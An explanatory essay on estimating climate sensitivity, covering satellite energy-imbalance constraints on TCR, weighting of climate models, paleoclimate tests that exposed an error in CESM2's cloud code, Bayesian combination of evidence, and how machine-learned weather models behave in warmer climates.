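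They propose a TCR of 1.9 to 2.6°C, where the temperature and satellite ranges overlap. They call this an "informed guess", and it should not be read as an ordinary 90% range, because the overlap narrows as the two estimates move apart, even though disagreement ought to make us less certain. *Constraints on climate change stabilization based on observations of Earth's energy imbalance* instead combines temperature and the imbalance in a single statistical method. It finds that even with low emissions, the planet's heating rate is very unlikely to start falling before the early 2040s, more than ten years later than the unadjusted models suggest.

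The "25% more" in the press report compares 2.25°C, the midpoint of the new range, with the IPCC's 1.8°C. Gyuleva applied the same percentage to a projection of 2.6°C by 2100 under current policies, which gives 3.25°C. But a new estimate of TCR can't change the part of that 2.6°C that has already happened. If that part is 1.4°C, increasing only the remaining 1.2°C by 25% gives a total of 2.9°C. The total could be higher if aerosols or ocean patterns have masked warming that will appear later.

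Swissinfo's *Switzerland's worst-case climate scenario now more likely, say scientists* reports that Gyuleva considers the satellite evidence the weakest part of the study because the record is short and models simulate absorbed sunlight less well than emitted heat. She repeated the analysis using only emitted heat and got the same result. Drew Shindell, a climate scientist at Duke University, told reporters he welcomed the filtering but was not yet convinced that the radiation trends are a good test of models.

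### Other explanations for the satellite trends

The size of the imbalance supports more moderate climate sensitivities than its trends do. Bimpiri, Hocking and Mauritsen (2026), in *Climate models with moderate climate sensitivity best simulate the magnitude of Earth's energy imbalance*, compared 239 runs of 30 CMIP6 models with the satellite record for 2001–2025. They first subtracted the energy that some models gain or lose through numerical errors, which is as much as 4 W/m² in a simulation with constant forcing. They found that the average imbalance was closely related to ECS, and that models with an ECS of 3 to 5°C matched the observations best. This counts against the least sensitive models, as Myhre's result does, but also against the most sensitive.

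In the main test, 13 of the 30 models matched the average imbalance and 10 matched its trend, but some of these matches are misleading. Many models had an imbalance that was too large at the start of the period and too small at the end, so their errors partly cancelled in the average. KACE-1-0-G came very close to the observed trend, but its imbalance hardly changed except for a jump between 2014 and 2015, where the historical simulation ends and the future scenario begins. The jump probably occurred because the modellers left volcanic particles out of the scenario. Someone selecting models by their trend would have ranked KACE-1-0-G near the top because of that jump.

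An error in the scenario can also worsen a model's fit. CESM2's imbalance dropped at the same point, apparently because the scenario added more volcanic particles than the real atmosphere contained. Bimpiri and colleagues estimate that without the drop, CESM2's trend for 1995–2035 would have been about twice as large and closer to the observed one.

Aerosols are a more serious complication. Live Science's *Earth's energy imbalance is much more extreme than climate models show* describes a study in which Seiji Yukimoto and colleagues compared 15 models with observations for 2001–2024. The models absorbed too little sunlight, especially after 2010, when China cut its pollution and new rules reduced ship emissions. Yukimoto suspects that the models underestimate how much less sunlight clouds reflect when the air is cleaner.

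If he is right, the satellite constraint could favour the wrong models. Suppose cleaner air caused much of the extra absorption, but every model underestimates this effect. A model could then match the satellites only if its clouds responded too strongly to warming, and it would exaggerate future warming. But scientists disagree about how much aerosols contributed. Bimpiri and colleagues cite one study in which falling aerosol pollution added to the upward trend in the simulated imbalance, and another, based on observations, in which aerosols had little effect on the trend.

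If cleaner air is responsible, as Yukimoto proposes, the imbalance should grow more slowly once aerosol levels stop falling, whereas it could keep growing if clouds are responding to warming. Testing this will require continued measurements, but Eos, a science news magazine, reports that several of the satellites that make them are due to go out of service.

### Why a few more years can change the answer

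A temperature trend over a few decades combines the forced response with internal variability, and nobody knows exactly how much forcing caused it. Let $b$ be the observed warming per decade, $v$ the part of it due to internal variability, and $f$ the increase in forcing per decade. The formula for implied TCR then becomes

$$\text{TCR}\approx F_{2\times}\,\frac{b-v}{f}$$

Suppose the planet warmed by 0.19°C per decade while forcing rose by 0.40 W/m² per decade. With $F_{2\times}=3.9$, TCR is about 1.85°C if variability contributed nothing. If variability was cooling the planet by 0.026°C per decade, as Gyuleva and colleagues estimate for 1981–2014, TCR is 2.1°C. TCR is also 2.1°C if variability contributed nothing but forcing rose by only 0.35 W/m² per decade because aerosol cooling declined less than expected. With both changes, it is 2.4°C, the top of the IPCC's range. If forcing rose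 by 0.45 W/m² per decade and variability contributed nothing, TCR is 1.65°C.

Using only more recent years reduces some of these problems but makes others worse. If yearly fluctuations were independent, a 24-year trend would be about 2.5 times as uncertain as a 44-year trend. But real fluctuations can last for decades, and Gyuleva and colleagues accept that variability alone could explain why their estimate rises from 1.8 to 2.0°C when they start in 2001 instead of 1981. A longer temperature record should help settle whether it does, but it would do less to reduce the uncertainty in the satellite constraint, most of which comes from differences between models with the same TCR.

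The filter can't fully solve the problem, because it learned what internal variability looks like from climate models, and the review of historical trends showed that most models fail to reproduce the pattern of Pacific warming. Armour and colleagues (2024), cited by Gyuleva and colleagues, found that this pattern has slowed global warming and that constraints based on past warming are largely invalid if the mismatch comes from an error shared by all models. If the pattern is temporary, the planet will warm faster when it ends. But if greenhouse gases are causing the pattern and it persists, adding the "missing" warming back would overestimate future warming.

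### Dropping a model or giving it less weight

The two ranges select quite different models from the 31 that Boardman and colleagues list.

| Accepted range of TCR | Models kept | Too low | Too high | Average TCR of models kept (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 31 | – | – | 1.97 |
| 1.2–2.4°C (IPCC) | 25 | 0 | 6 | 1.81 |
| 1.9–2.6°C (Gyuleva and colleagues) | 13 | 14 | 4 | 2.15 |

Even the higher range does not support the claim that the discarded models were right, since it includes only two of the six. One of them is the UK Met Office model with an ECS of about 5.5°C, whose TCR is 2.55°C. It falls within the range only because Gyuleva and colleagues took their upper limit from temperatures since 2001. The limit from temperatures since 1981 is 2.3°C, which would have excluded both models.

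Another test selects a different set of models. SciTechDaily's *Could Climate Change Be Worse Than We Thought?* reports that researchers at EPFL, a Swiss university, graded models on how well they reproduce observed sea surface temperatures. About a third did poorly. Another third did well and had high climate sensitivity, and the researchers argue that people should take these models seriously.

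When the choice of test or starting year matters this much, giving a doubtful model a low weight is safer than dropping it. Suppose a planner gives the hot models a combined weight of 5%, and new observations are three times as probable if those models are right as they are if the others are right. The hot models' weight rises to 0.15/(0.15 + 0.95), or about 14%. If the planner had dropped them, their weight would still be zero, however strong the new evidence was. A low weight also keeps the average from being too warm, which was the reason for Hausfather's advice.

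Some decisions hardly depend on which models are chosen. Switzerland's national climate scenarios describe the country at 1.5, 2 or 3°C of global warming, without giving dates. Gyuleva told Swissinfo that her results don't change what happens in a 3°C world, only how soon or how likely that world is. An engineer can use the 3°C scenario to design a drainage system without deciding which models are right about TCR. But a government deciding when to build it still needs to know how fast the planet will warm, and should check whether its plan would also work if the hot models are right.

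## Testing on ancient climates and combining the evidence

Recent trends cover roughly 1.4°C of warming, and many projections for 2100 describe about twice that. Only ancient climates provide a record of larger forced changes. They also lasted for thousands of years, so the oceans had time to adjust and N, the heat still going into the planet, was close to zero. The energy equation then reduces to F = λΔT, without the deep-ocean heat uptake that complicates tests on the past century.

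*Simulation of the Eocene hothouse climate using CESM2* (Zhu, 2023) uses a very cold period and a very hot one to assess the sensitivity of climate models. In *Paleoclimate pattern effects help constrain climate sensitivity and 21st-century warming* (January 2026), Cooper, Armour and colleagues focus on the Pliocene, which they consider the closest match to the warming expected soon.

| Period | When | Carbon dioxide (parts per million) | Global temperature compared with pre-industrial | Ice sheets |
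|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last Glacial Maximum | About 21,000 years ago | 190 | About 6°C colder | Much larger than today |
| Mid-Pliocene | 3.3 to 3.0 million years ago | Near 400 | About 4°C warmer | Smaller in Greenland and West Antarctica |
| Early Eocene | About 50 million years ago | About 1,500 | About 14°C warmer | None |

Carbon dioxide in the Eocene was about 2.4 doublings above the pre-industrial level of about 284 parts per million. At 4 W/m² per doubling, that is a forcing of 9.6 W/m² from carbon dioxide alone.

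### From shells and ice to a simulation

Nobody had a thermometer in the Eocene, so both the temperatures and the forcing have to be inferred. A test usually runs like this:

1. Researchers estimate temperatures from proxies, which are natural materials whose properties depended on the temperature when they formed. Examples are the chemistry of fossil shells and the kinds of plants that grew in a place.
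2. They estimate the forcing. Air bubbles in ice give the carbon dioxide level for the Last Glacial Maximum. The Eocene is far older than any ice core, so its level has to come from chemical and plant proxies. Geological evidence shows where the ice sheets, coastlines and forests were.
3. They run the climate model with these conditions until its temperature has nearly settled, and run it again with pre-industrial conditions.
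4. They compare the difference between the two runs with the difference that the proxies indicate.

The estimates in the first two steps can change considerably. Scientists used to put the Pliocene about 3°C above pre-industrial temperatures, but newer reconstructions put it at about 4°C. The usual figure for glacial cooling has risen from 5°C to 6°C. Agreement between proxies that work in different ways is therefore valuable. *Global ocean cooling of 2.3°C during the last glacial maximum* (Seltzer, Davidson and colleagues, 2024) bases its estimate on inert gases from the ancient atmosphere, whose amounts depend on how much gas the cold ocean had dissolved. Its 2.3°C figure is an average for the whole ocean, including deep water that was already close to freezing, so it can't be compared directly with the 6°C at the surface, but errors in shell chemistry don't affect it.

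Proxies also come from scattered places, mostly in the northern hemisphere and the tropics. To get a complete map, researchers use data assimilation. They start with a set of climate model runs and adjust them towards the proxies, giving more weight to whichever is less uncertain. Where there are few proxies, the map depends heavily on the models, which matters to a planner who might otherwise treat it as an observation.

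### How the ice age exposed CESM2

CESM2 comes from the National Center for Atmospheric Research (NCAR), which also built CAM2, the model whose convection formula failed in five-day forecasts. CESM2 did well against modern data. It reproduced the size of the 20th century's warming, and its clouds over the Southern Ocean had a more realistic mix of ice and liquid water than those of its predecessor, CESM1. Its TCR of 2.06°C lies inside the IPCC's range, so someone selecting models by TCR would have kept it, even though its ECS was 5.3°C.

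Earlier models had needed substantial changes to their physics to reproduce the extreme warmth of the Eocene. *Simulation of Eocene extreme warmth and high climate sensitivity through cloud feedbacks* (Zhu, Poulsen and Tierney, 2019) showed that CESM2's predecessor, CESM1.2, could do it with carbon dioxide levels taken from proxies. Zhu and Poulsen, with Bette Otto-Bliesner of NCAR, then tested CESM2 in the letter *High climate sensitivity in CMIP6 model not supported by paleoclimate* (2020). UCAR, the consortium that manages NCAR, summarized the main results in a news release, *Simulation of past climate shows recent models may be too sensitive* (2020). CESM2's Eocene was at least 6°C warmer than the geological estimates. Tropical land exceeded 55°C, too hot for photosynthesis, although fossils show that rainforests grew in the tropics at the time.

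A model's error in an Eocene test might come from a carbon dioxide estimate that was too high. That explanation doesn't work for the ice age, where the level is measured from air bubbles in ice. In *Assessment of Equilibrium Climate Sensitivity of the Community Earth System Model* (Zhu et al., 2021), CESM2 cooled by more than 11°C at the Last Glacial Maximum, whereas proxies suggest about 6°C. The researchers made one glacial run of 500 simulated years, according to NCAR's *CESM2 Last Glacial Maximum Simulation*. One run was enough, because internal variability can't explain a 5°C error in a global average.

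CESM2 was too warm in a warm period and too cold in a cold one, as expected of an oversensitive model. For proxy errors to produce the same result, the proxies would have to read too cool in the warm period and too warm in the cold one.

### One line of code

Zhu and several of the same researchers then used the ice age to look for the fault. They replaced CESM2's new cloud formulas with older ones, one at a time, and reran the ice age simulation for 100 model years each time. They used a coarser grid to save computing time and calculated ECS with a simplified ocean, so the standard version's ECS in this table is higher than 5.3°C.

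| Version of CESM2 | Glacial cooling after 100 years (°C) | ECS (°C) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 9.0 | 6.1 |
| Older formula for how ice forms in clouds | 5.9 | 3.8 |
| Older formulas for turbulence and shallow clouds | 8.9 | 6.2 |
| Limit on ice particles removed | 6.8 | 5.0 |
| Limit removed and shorter time step | 6.4 | 4.0 |

Restoring the old ice formula would have fixed the simulated glacial climate, but the new formula was based on better physics. The researchers traced the problem to the new formula's interaction with a limit on the number of ice particles in a cloud. An earlier version of the model had included this limit to stop the old formula from producing too many particles, and developers did not update it when they replaced the formula. The new formula could then add ice to a cloud without adding particles, so the particles grew unrealistically large and fell out.

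The researchers removed the limit with one line of code, but this gave clouds in the northern mid-latitudes roughly ten times too many ice particles. They brought the number back down by cutting the time step for cloud processes from 600 seconds to 75. After minor tuning, the resulting version had an ECS of 3.9°C and a glacial cooling of about 7°C.

Like the standard model, the new version reproduces the warming since 1850. It responds less to greenhouse gases, but its aerosols also affect clouds about 20% less, and the reduced cooling compensates. Two versions of one real model therefore fit the past century about equally well while differing in ECS by 1.4°C, which is the underdetermination that Oreskes and colleagues warned about.

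Most of the excess sensitivity also took more than 20 years to appear. When Zhu's team estimated ECS from only the first 20 years after quadrupling carbon dioxide, they got 3.4°C for the standard version and 3.2°C for the new one, so even a perfect 20-year experiment would barely have distinguished the two.

### A repaired model meets the Eocene

The researchers had tuned the new version to the ice age, but the Eocene was still an independent test. Zhu reported in 2023 that the new version did better on that test than standard CESM2 but was "not good enough". Under realistic Eocene conditions, the temperature in standard CESM2 kept climbing instead of settling.

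The researchers first suspected the code that calculates how heat passes through the air, because its tables did not extend to such high temperatures, but replacing it did not help. They then turned to the turbulence formula, which probably dried out low clouds too much as the climate warmed. Raising one of the formula's settings by 20% stabilised the Eocene simulation and lowered the model's ECS.

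In the glacial tests, replacing the same formula had changed the cooling by only 0.1°C, so those tests barely revealed a fault that had a large effect in a hot climate. Someone using ancient climates to judge a projection for 2100 should therefore put more weight on warm periods, or at least want a model to pass tests on both warm and cold ones. After this second repair, the Eocene temperatures had also been used for tuning.

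### Sensitivity that depends on the climate

The Eocene is an imperfect guide to this century because a model's sensitivity can change as its climate warms. *Study of ancient climate suggests future warming could accelerate* (2019), a news report on the successful CESM1.2 simulations, gives that model an ECS of 4.2°C in today's climate and more than 6.6°C in the Eocene. Even if the model were perfect, a planner who used the Eocene value for the next doubling of CO2 would overestimate the warming by more than 2°C.

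The effect can matter at much lower temperatures. *The Cloud Feedback Model Intercomparison Project (CFMIP) contribution to CMIP7* reports that CESM2's sensitivity nearly doubles between experiments with twice and four times the pre-industrial carbon dioxide. In most models, feedbacks become more amplifying as the climate warms, but by very different amounts. For such models, an ECS estimated from quadrupled carbon dioxide can overstate the warming from a single doubling. CMIP7 includes experiments that halve, double and quadruple carbon dioxide, partly to measure this effect.

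This leaves some room to defend a high-sensitivity model that fails only in the Eocene, because it might simulate clouds correctly at 3°C of warming but not at 14°C. CESM2 is harder to defend because it also failed in the ice age, when most models would be less sensitive than in today's climate.

### Ice sheets and the pattern of temperature

Ice sheets caused much of the ice age's cooling. A sheet of ice kilometres thick reflects sunlight, diverts winds and cools the oceans downwind, and today's rising carbon dioxide does none of this. In *Last Glacial Maximum pattern effects reduce climate sensitivity estimates*, Cooper, Armour and colleagues (2024) examined how much the ice sheets' effects change λ.

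The answer depends on the pattern effect, the way λ varies with where the surface warms or cools. Warming in the western tropical Pacific, where air rises high into the atmosphere, lets the planet shed heat efficiently. Warming over cooler oceans tends to break up the low clouds that reflect sunlight, so the planet sheds less heat. Two climates with the same global temperature can therefore lose different amounts of heat.

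To measure the effect, Cooper's team ran atmosphere models with sea temperatures and sea ice set in advance. One run used pre-industrial values, another used the pattern that models predict for doubled carbon dioxide, and others used reconstructions of the ice age. Everything else stayed fixed, so any change in the planet's heat loss came from the change in the surface. The team divided the change in heat loss by the change in global temperature to get λ for each pattern.

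They used five atmosphere models and four reconstructions. In every combination, λ was smaller for the ice age than for doubled carbon dioxide, by about 0.4 W/m² per degree on average. The reconstructions disagree about the tropics but all show strong cooling in the North Pacific and North Atlantic, where low clouds increased and reflected more sunlight. The difference reversed sign in only one extra test, which used the most extreme quarter of one reconstruction's possible maps. Many of those maps showed the Southern Ocean warming during the ice age, which other evidence makes unlikely.

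In the 2026 study, the team found a similar result for the Pliocene. Smaller ice sheets, different coastlines and more northern vegetation amplified the warming of the Southern Ocean and the North Atlantic, and low clouds there thinned. For both periods, the team's central estimate is that λ was 0.37 W/m² per degree smaller than it would be for doubled carbon dioxide.

A simplified version of the calculation, using the team's central values and a forcing of 4 W/m² for doubled carbon dioxide, shows how much this matters.

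| | Last Glacial Maximum | Pliocene |
|---|---|---|
| Forcing from greenhouse gases (W/m²) | −3.1 | 2.2 |
| Forcing from ice sheets, land, vegetation and dust (W/m²) | −5.3 | 1.7 |
| Temperature change (°C) | −6.0 | 4.1 |
| λ = F/ΔT (W/m² per degree) | 1.40 | 0.95 |
| ECS without correction (°C) | 2.9 | 4.2 |
| λ after adding 0.37 | 1.77 | 1.32 |
| ECS after correction (°C) | 2.3 | 3.0 |

The estimates from the two periods differ by 1.3°C before the correction and by 0.7°C after it. Earlier assessments had adjusted the glacial estimate in the opposite direction because they assumed that colder climates are less sensitive. With these numbers, that adjustment would lower λ from 1.40 to 1.10 and raise ECS to 3.6°C. Cooper's team found some sign of that tendency, but the pattern effect outweighed it.

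The forcings remain a weak point. Nobody has measured how much dust or vegetation cooled the ice age, and the total for everything except carbon dioxide has a standard error of 2 W/m². Subtracting 2 W/m² from the glacial column would give a corrected ECS of 2.8°C instead of 2.3°C.

The correction also relies on five atmosphere models to estimate how clouds respond to each pattern, although ancient climates were meant to provide a check on such models. One of the five is the atmosphere model from CESM2, whose clouds failed the glacial test. To support the correction, the team cites work in which atmosphere models given observed sea temperatures tend to reproduce the observed changes in radiation. The five models also come from climate models with ECS values from 2.95 to 5.54°C, so a reduction in λ that appears in all of them does not depend on choosing insensitive models.

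### Putting the lines of evidence together

The ancient climates alone leave a wide range. Using only the Pliocene, with the correction, the 66% range for ECS is 2.4 to 7.2°C. Steven Sherwood and colleagues, in a 2020 assessment for the World Climate Research Programme, combined ancient climates with warming since the 19th century and with the physical understanding of individual feedbacks such as clouds. For each line of evidence $E_i$, they calculated how probable that evidence would be for every possible sensitivity $S$, and multiplied the results:

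$$p(S\mid E_1,E_2,E_3)\propto p(S)\,p(E_1\mid S)\,p(E_2\mid S)\,p(E_3\mid S)$$

A value of $S$ gets a low probability if it makes any one line of evidence very improbable, however well it fits the others, so combining several wide ranges can give a narrow one. The likely range for $S$ was 2.6 to 3.9°C, and it strongly influenced the IPCC's own likely range.

The term $p(S)$ is the prior, the probability given to each sensitivity before looking at the evidence. Sherwood's team gave equal probability to equal intervals of λ, and tested the alternative of equal intervals of $S$. With a forcing of 4 W/m², an ECS of 2 to 4°C corresponds to λ between 1 and 2, and an ECS of 4 to 8°C to λ between 0.5 and 1. The lower ECS range therefore starts out twice as probable as the upper one under equal intervals of λ, but half as probable under equal intervals of $S$. Good evidence reduces the influence of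 this choice. In the 2026 update by Cooper and colleagues, changing the prior moves the best estimate from 2.8 to 3.1°C.

Nic Lewis, who had also commented on the test of old projections, challenged the assessment in *Objectively combining climate sensitivity evidence* (2022). He kept the equations but replaced the chosen prior with one computed from the structure of the problem, corrected how the team had calculated some of the probabilities, and substituted input values that he considered more recent or better justified. His estimate of ECS was lower, mostly because of the new inputs.

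| Assessment | Best estimate of ECS (°C) | 66% range (°C) | 90% range (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sherwood and colleagues, 2020 | 3.1 | 2.6–3.9 | 2.3–4.7 |
| Lewis, 2022 | 2.2 | 1.75–2.7 | 1.55–3.2 |
| Cooper and colleagues, 2024 | 2.9 | 2.4–3.5 | 2.1–4.1 |
| Cooper and colleagues, 2026 | 2.8 | 2.4–3.4 | 2.1–4.0 |

The 66% ranges of Sherwood and Lewis barely overlap, although the two analyses use the same equations and much of the same evidence. Neither range can be wide enough to cover the judgments on which they differ, such as which estimate of aerosol forcing to believe. Planners have reason to use a wider range when careful analysts disagree this much.

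The two later assessments use Sherwood's framework, with a colder ice age and the pattern effects added. They mainly lower the top of the range, the opposite of what the recent satellite trends suggested. For a scenario with intermediate emissions, the 2026 study gives a 90% range of 1.9 to 3.2°C for warming by 2081–2100, compared with 2.1 to 3.5°C without the pattern effects. It assumes that no ice sheets disappear this century. Losing the West Antarctic ice sheet could eventually change the pattern of ocean warming and set off the same cloud feedbacks that amplified the Pliocene's warmth.

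### When the errors are shared

Multiplying the probabilities is only right if the errors in the different lines of evidence are independent. Suppose three estimates of ECS each have a standard error σ of 0.4°C, and we average them. If the errors of every pair have a correlation ρ, the standard error of the average of $n$ estimates is

$$\sigma_{\text{avg}}=\sigma\sqrt{\frac{1+(n-1)\rho}{n}}$$

For independent errors this gives 0.4 × √(1/3), or 0.23°C. With a correlation of 0.5 it gives 0.4 × √(2/3), or 0.33°C. An analyst who wrongly assumed the errors were independent would report a 90% range of ±0.38°C, but that range would contain the true value only about three times in four.

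Adding more estimates does little to help. With a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of the average stays above 0.4 × √0.5, or 0.28°C, however many estimates are included, and two independent estimates would be enough to reach that figure. A fourth or fifth study that uses the same methods therefore reduces the uncertainty much less than a study whose errors have a different source.

The estimates from the ice age and the Pliocene share errors, since their corrections for the pattern effect come from the same five atmosphere models and overlapping methods of reconstruction. Cooper and colleagues found a correlation of 0.56 between the two pattern effects, but allowing for it changed their ECS range by less than 0.1°C. The pattern effect is only one source of error in each estimate, and Cooper and colleagues treat the errors in past temperatures and forcings as independent, so the correlation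 between the complete estimates is much lower than 0.56.

Their check covers only the errors that differ between the models and reconstructions they used. The North Atlantic cooled strongly in the ice age and warmed strongly in the Pliocene. If all five atmosphere models exaggerate how low clouds there respond to sea temperature, the corrections for both periods are too large, and comparing the models would not reveal the error.

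### Whether agreement among models confirms anything

Philosophers have argued about the same problem in terms of robustness. In *Model robustness as a confirmatory virtue* (2015), Elisabeth Lloyd argues that agreement among climate models, combined with varied evidence for their details, can support the causal core they share, in which greenhouse gases trap heat. The models differ in their grids, clouds and many other details, and separate observations support many of those details. If such varied models all reproduce the observed warming when they include greenhouse gases, their success is unlikely to depend on any one model's simplifications.

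Parker reached a more sceptical conclusion in *When Climate Models Agree* (2011). Agreement among models would be good evidence for a projection if scientists had reason to think that the group very probably included a model that was right about it, because all the models project the same thing. Parker finds that scientists generally lack such a reason for interesting claims about future climate. The groups contain whatever models the centres have built, and nobody designed the groups to cover the ways a model could be wrong. She concludes that the other arguments from agreement she considers don't currently justify much extra confidence either.

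The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because they are mostly about different claims. Lloyd's argument is strongest for the claim that greenhouse gases cause warming, which physics and observations support even without a full climate model. Parker's doubts apply to more specific projections, such as summer rainfall in one river basin, which depend on details that the models might all get wrong in the same way.

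Agreement among models is weaker evidence when they share mistakes. Suppose that drier and wetter summers seem equally likely in a basin, that each of three models has a 70% chance of getting the direction right, and that all three project drier summers. With independent errors, the probability of all three projecting drier summers is 0.7³, or 0.343, if summers will become drier, and 0.3³, or 0.027, if they will become wetter. Their agreement therefore raises the probability of drier summers from 50% to 93%. If all three use the same convection formula and it alone determines the answer, they are effectively one model, and the probability rises only to 70%.

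Models that share code or whose developers made similar choices fall somewhere between these cases. When UCAR reported the Eocene result, 10 of the 27 CMIP6 models had an ECS above 4.5°C. That count may make the support for a high sensitivity look stronger than it is. In CESM2, at least, much of the high sensitivity came from an outdated limit on ice particles and a long time step, which researchers found by comparing the model with the ice age.

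## Machine-learned weather models in a warmer climate

Every climate model described so far has the laws of motion and the conservation of energy built in. Since about 2022, researchers have also built weather models that learn from past weather instead. These models provide a direct test of the seamless argument. If good forecasts are evidence of a correct response to warming, models that forecast better than physics-based ones should also respond to warming at least as well.

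### Learning from past weather maps

Most of these models learn from ERA5, a reanalysis, which is a reconstruction of past weather that combines old observations with a forecasting model. A neural network $G$ contains a very large number of adjustable values, φ. It takes the ERA5 map for one moment, $x(t)$, and predicts the map a short time later, often six hours. The computer then adjusts φ to reduce the average squared error over several decades of such pairs:

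$$L(\phi)=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left\|G_\phi\big(x(t_k)\big)-x(t_k+6\text{ h})\right\|^2$$

To forecast ten days ahead, the network uses its own output as the next input 40 times, which takes minutes on a single graphics processor. Most learned models still start from a weather centre's analysis, which a physics-based model helps to produce.

A network trained to minimize squared error learns to predict the average of the possible outcomes, so its forecasts become too smooth. Newer learned models produce ensembles instead.

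Researchers have adapted the approach to climate in two main ways. The Ai2 Climate Emulator (ACE), from the Allen Institute for AI, replaces the whole atmosphere model with a network. Users supply the sea surface temperatures and, in most versions, the carbon dioxide level. NeuralGCM, a hybrid from Google Research, keeps a dynamical core, the part of a conventional model that solves the equations of motion on the grid, but replaces the parametrizations with a network.

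### Record heat

Learned ensembles now forecast temperature better than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, compared them over land for 2022, using the continuous ranked probability score:

$$\text{CRPS}=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\big[P(z)-\mathbf{1}\{x\le z\}\big]^2dz$$

Here $P(z)$ is the forecast probability that the temperature will be at most $z$, and the second term is 1 if the actual temperature $x$ was at most $z$ and 0 otherwise. Lower scores are better. Three days ahead, the learned models WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen scored 25% and 17% lower than ECMWF's ensemble. A standard statistical correction to the ensemble's forecasts lowered its score by 14%, so errors that are easy to correct caused much of the gap.

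The learned models also did better on record heat. Between 39 and 45% of records were hotter than every member of ECMWF's ensemble, compared with 9 to 17% for WeatherNext 2.

Z. Zhang and colleagues had reported earlier in 2026 that learned models underestimate records, and by more when the record is broken by a wider margin. But they tested models that give a single forecast close to the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose the correct forecast for tomorrow is 38°C, give or take 1°C, and the record is 40°C. If tomorrow breaks the record, a model that correctly forecast the average of 38°C will have been at least 2°C too low. Underestimating records in this way therefore doesn't prove that a model can't extrapolate.

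*Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) tested four learned ensembles on temperatures even further outside the local record. It restricted the score to temperatures above a threshold and raised the threshold in steps. Two days ahead, the learned models beat ECMWF's ensemble by 18 to 34% at the old record and by 55 to 62% at two standard deviations beyond it. The standard deviation measures how much the same calendar month's maximum varies from year to year.

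These figures are less impressive than they look. Only 28 observations in the year passed the highest threshold, and on those WeatherNext 2 did 18% worse than ECMWF's ensemble on the ordinary score. With the threshold set at the old record, about 99% of its gain came from cases where no record was broken, so the gain was mostly from fewer false alarms. The comparison also used ERA5 as the truth. When Van Velthoven and colleagues used ECMWF's own analyses instead, three of the four learned models generally did worse than ECMWF's ensemble at the old record, though most regained an advantage at higher thresholds.

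A local record is also a limited test of extrapolation, because a model trained on global data may have learned from similar conditions elsewhere. Temperatures near 40°C were new to London in July 2022, but ERA5 contains decades of such days in hotter places. A much warmer planet would have conditions that appear nowhere in ERA5.

Tropical cyclones raise the same problem. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) cites Sun and colleagues (2025) among the evaluations that found serious shortcomings in machine-learned forecasts of severe cyclones. It then tests three newer ensembles on 178 cyclones. The two operational ones beat ECMWF's ensemble by a wider margin near cyclones than over the whole globe. This average improvement doesn't show whether a model could forecast a storm stronger than any in its training data.

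### Starting a forecast in 1955 or 2049

A more demanding test is to start the forecasts in a different climate. *Robustness of AI-based weather forecasts in a changing climate* (Rackow, Koldunov and colleagues, 2024) did this with ECMWF's AIFS, Google DeepMind's GraphCast and Huawei's Pangu-Weather. Each model ran a ten-day forecast from every day of 1955, 2023 and a physics-based simulation of 2049. The year 1955 was about 1.4°C colder than 2023, and the simulated 2049 was about 1.5°C warmer.

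The forecasts were skilful in all three climates, and their typical errors in 2049 were about as large as in 2023. Rackow and colleagues suggest that the dynamics behind day-to-day weather, such as large atmospheric waves, change little as the planet warms. But the average temperature drifted during the forecasts:

| Model | Drift in 1955 (°C per day) | Drift in 2023 | Drift in 2049 |
|---|---|---|---|
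| AIFS | +0.03 | About 0 | −0.04 |
| GraphCast | +0.03 | About 0 | About 0 |
| Pangu-Weather | −0.03 | −0.03 | −0.07 |

AIFS drifted towards its training climate in both cases, warming in the cold climate and cooling in the warm one. Pangu-Weather cooled everywhere, and only its faster cooling in 2049 suggests a similar drift. In 2049, GraphCast cooled over land and warmed over tropical oceans, and it looks best for that year because these errors cancelled in the global average.

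The same problem already affects forecasts of the present climate. *Forecasting the Future with Yesterday's Climate* (Landsberg and Barnes, 2025) examined machine-learned forecasts of northern winter temperatures over land from December 2020 to February 2025. At nine days ahead, FourCastNet was 0.45°C too cold on average, and 0.91°C too cold in the hottest tenth of its forecasts. Pangu-Weather's average error was 0.07°C at nine days but 0.26°C at two. The temperatures both models forecast most resembled those of 15 to 20 years earlier.

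Landsberg and Barnes also tried using the temperature from nine days before as the forecast. This predicts individual days poorly, but it gave almost exactly the right average climate.

### Warming the oceans by 4°C

Climate scientists' standard test for larger changes compares a run that uses observed sea surface temperatures with one in which the sea is a few degrees warmer everywhere. The Max Planck developers used this test to estimate λ. Physics-based models agree on several results, including that land warms more than the ocean and that global rainfall increases by about 3% per degree. The test leaves out slow modes such as the warming of the deep ocean, because the researchers choose the sea temperatures.

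*AIMIP Phase 1* (Henn, Bretherton and colleagues, 2026) compares eight learned or hybrid models from six groups, in an exercise modelled on CMIP. Each model was to train only on ERA5 data from 1979–2014, simulate 1979–2024 using observed sea temperatures, and then repeat the simulation twice, with the sea 2°C and 4°C warmer. GFDL-CM4, a physics-based model, served as the comparison.

In the historical runs, most of the learned models were closer to ERA5 than GFDL-CM4 was, as expected, because they had been trained on ERA5 and GFDL-CM4 had not been tuned to it. They also reproduced the effects of El Niño about as well as GFDL-CM4 did. With a warmer sea, however, their air temperature results differed widely.

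| Model | Type | Warming in 2015–2024 | Response to a warmer sea |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralGCM | Hybrid | Captured fairly well | Land warms more than ocean, as expected |
| DLESyM | Fully learned | Captured fairly well | Land warms more than ocean, as expected |
| ArchesWeather and ArchesWeatherGen | Fully learned | Captured fairly well | Warming, but no extra warming over land |
| ACE2.1, cBottle and MD-1.5 | Fully learned | Too weak | Too little warming over the ocean, cooling over land |

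The three models that cooled the land had also underestimated recent warming, so a test on recent trends would have given some sign of the failure. That test would not have been enough, because ArchesWeather passed it and still got land temperatures wrong. *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026) likewise calls good historical runs necessary but insufficient.

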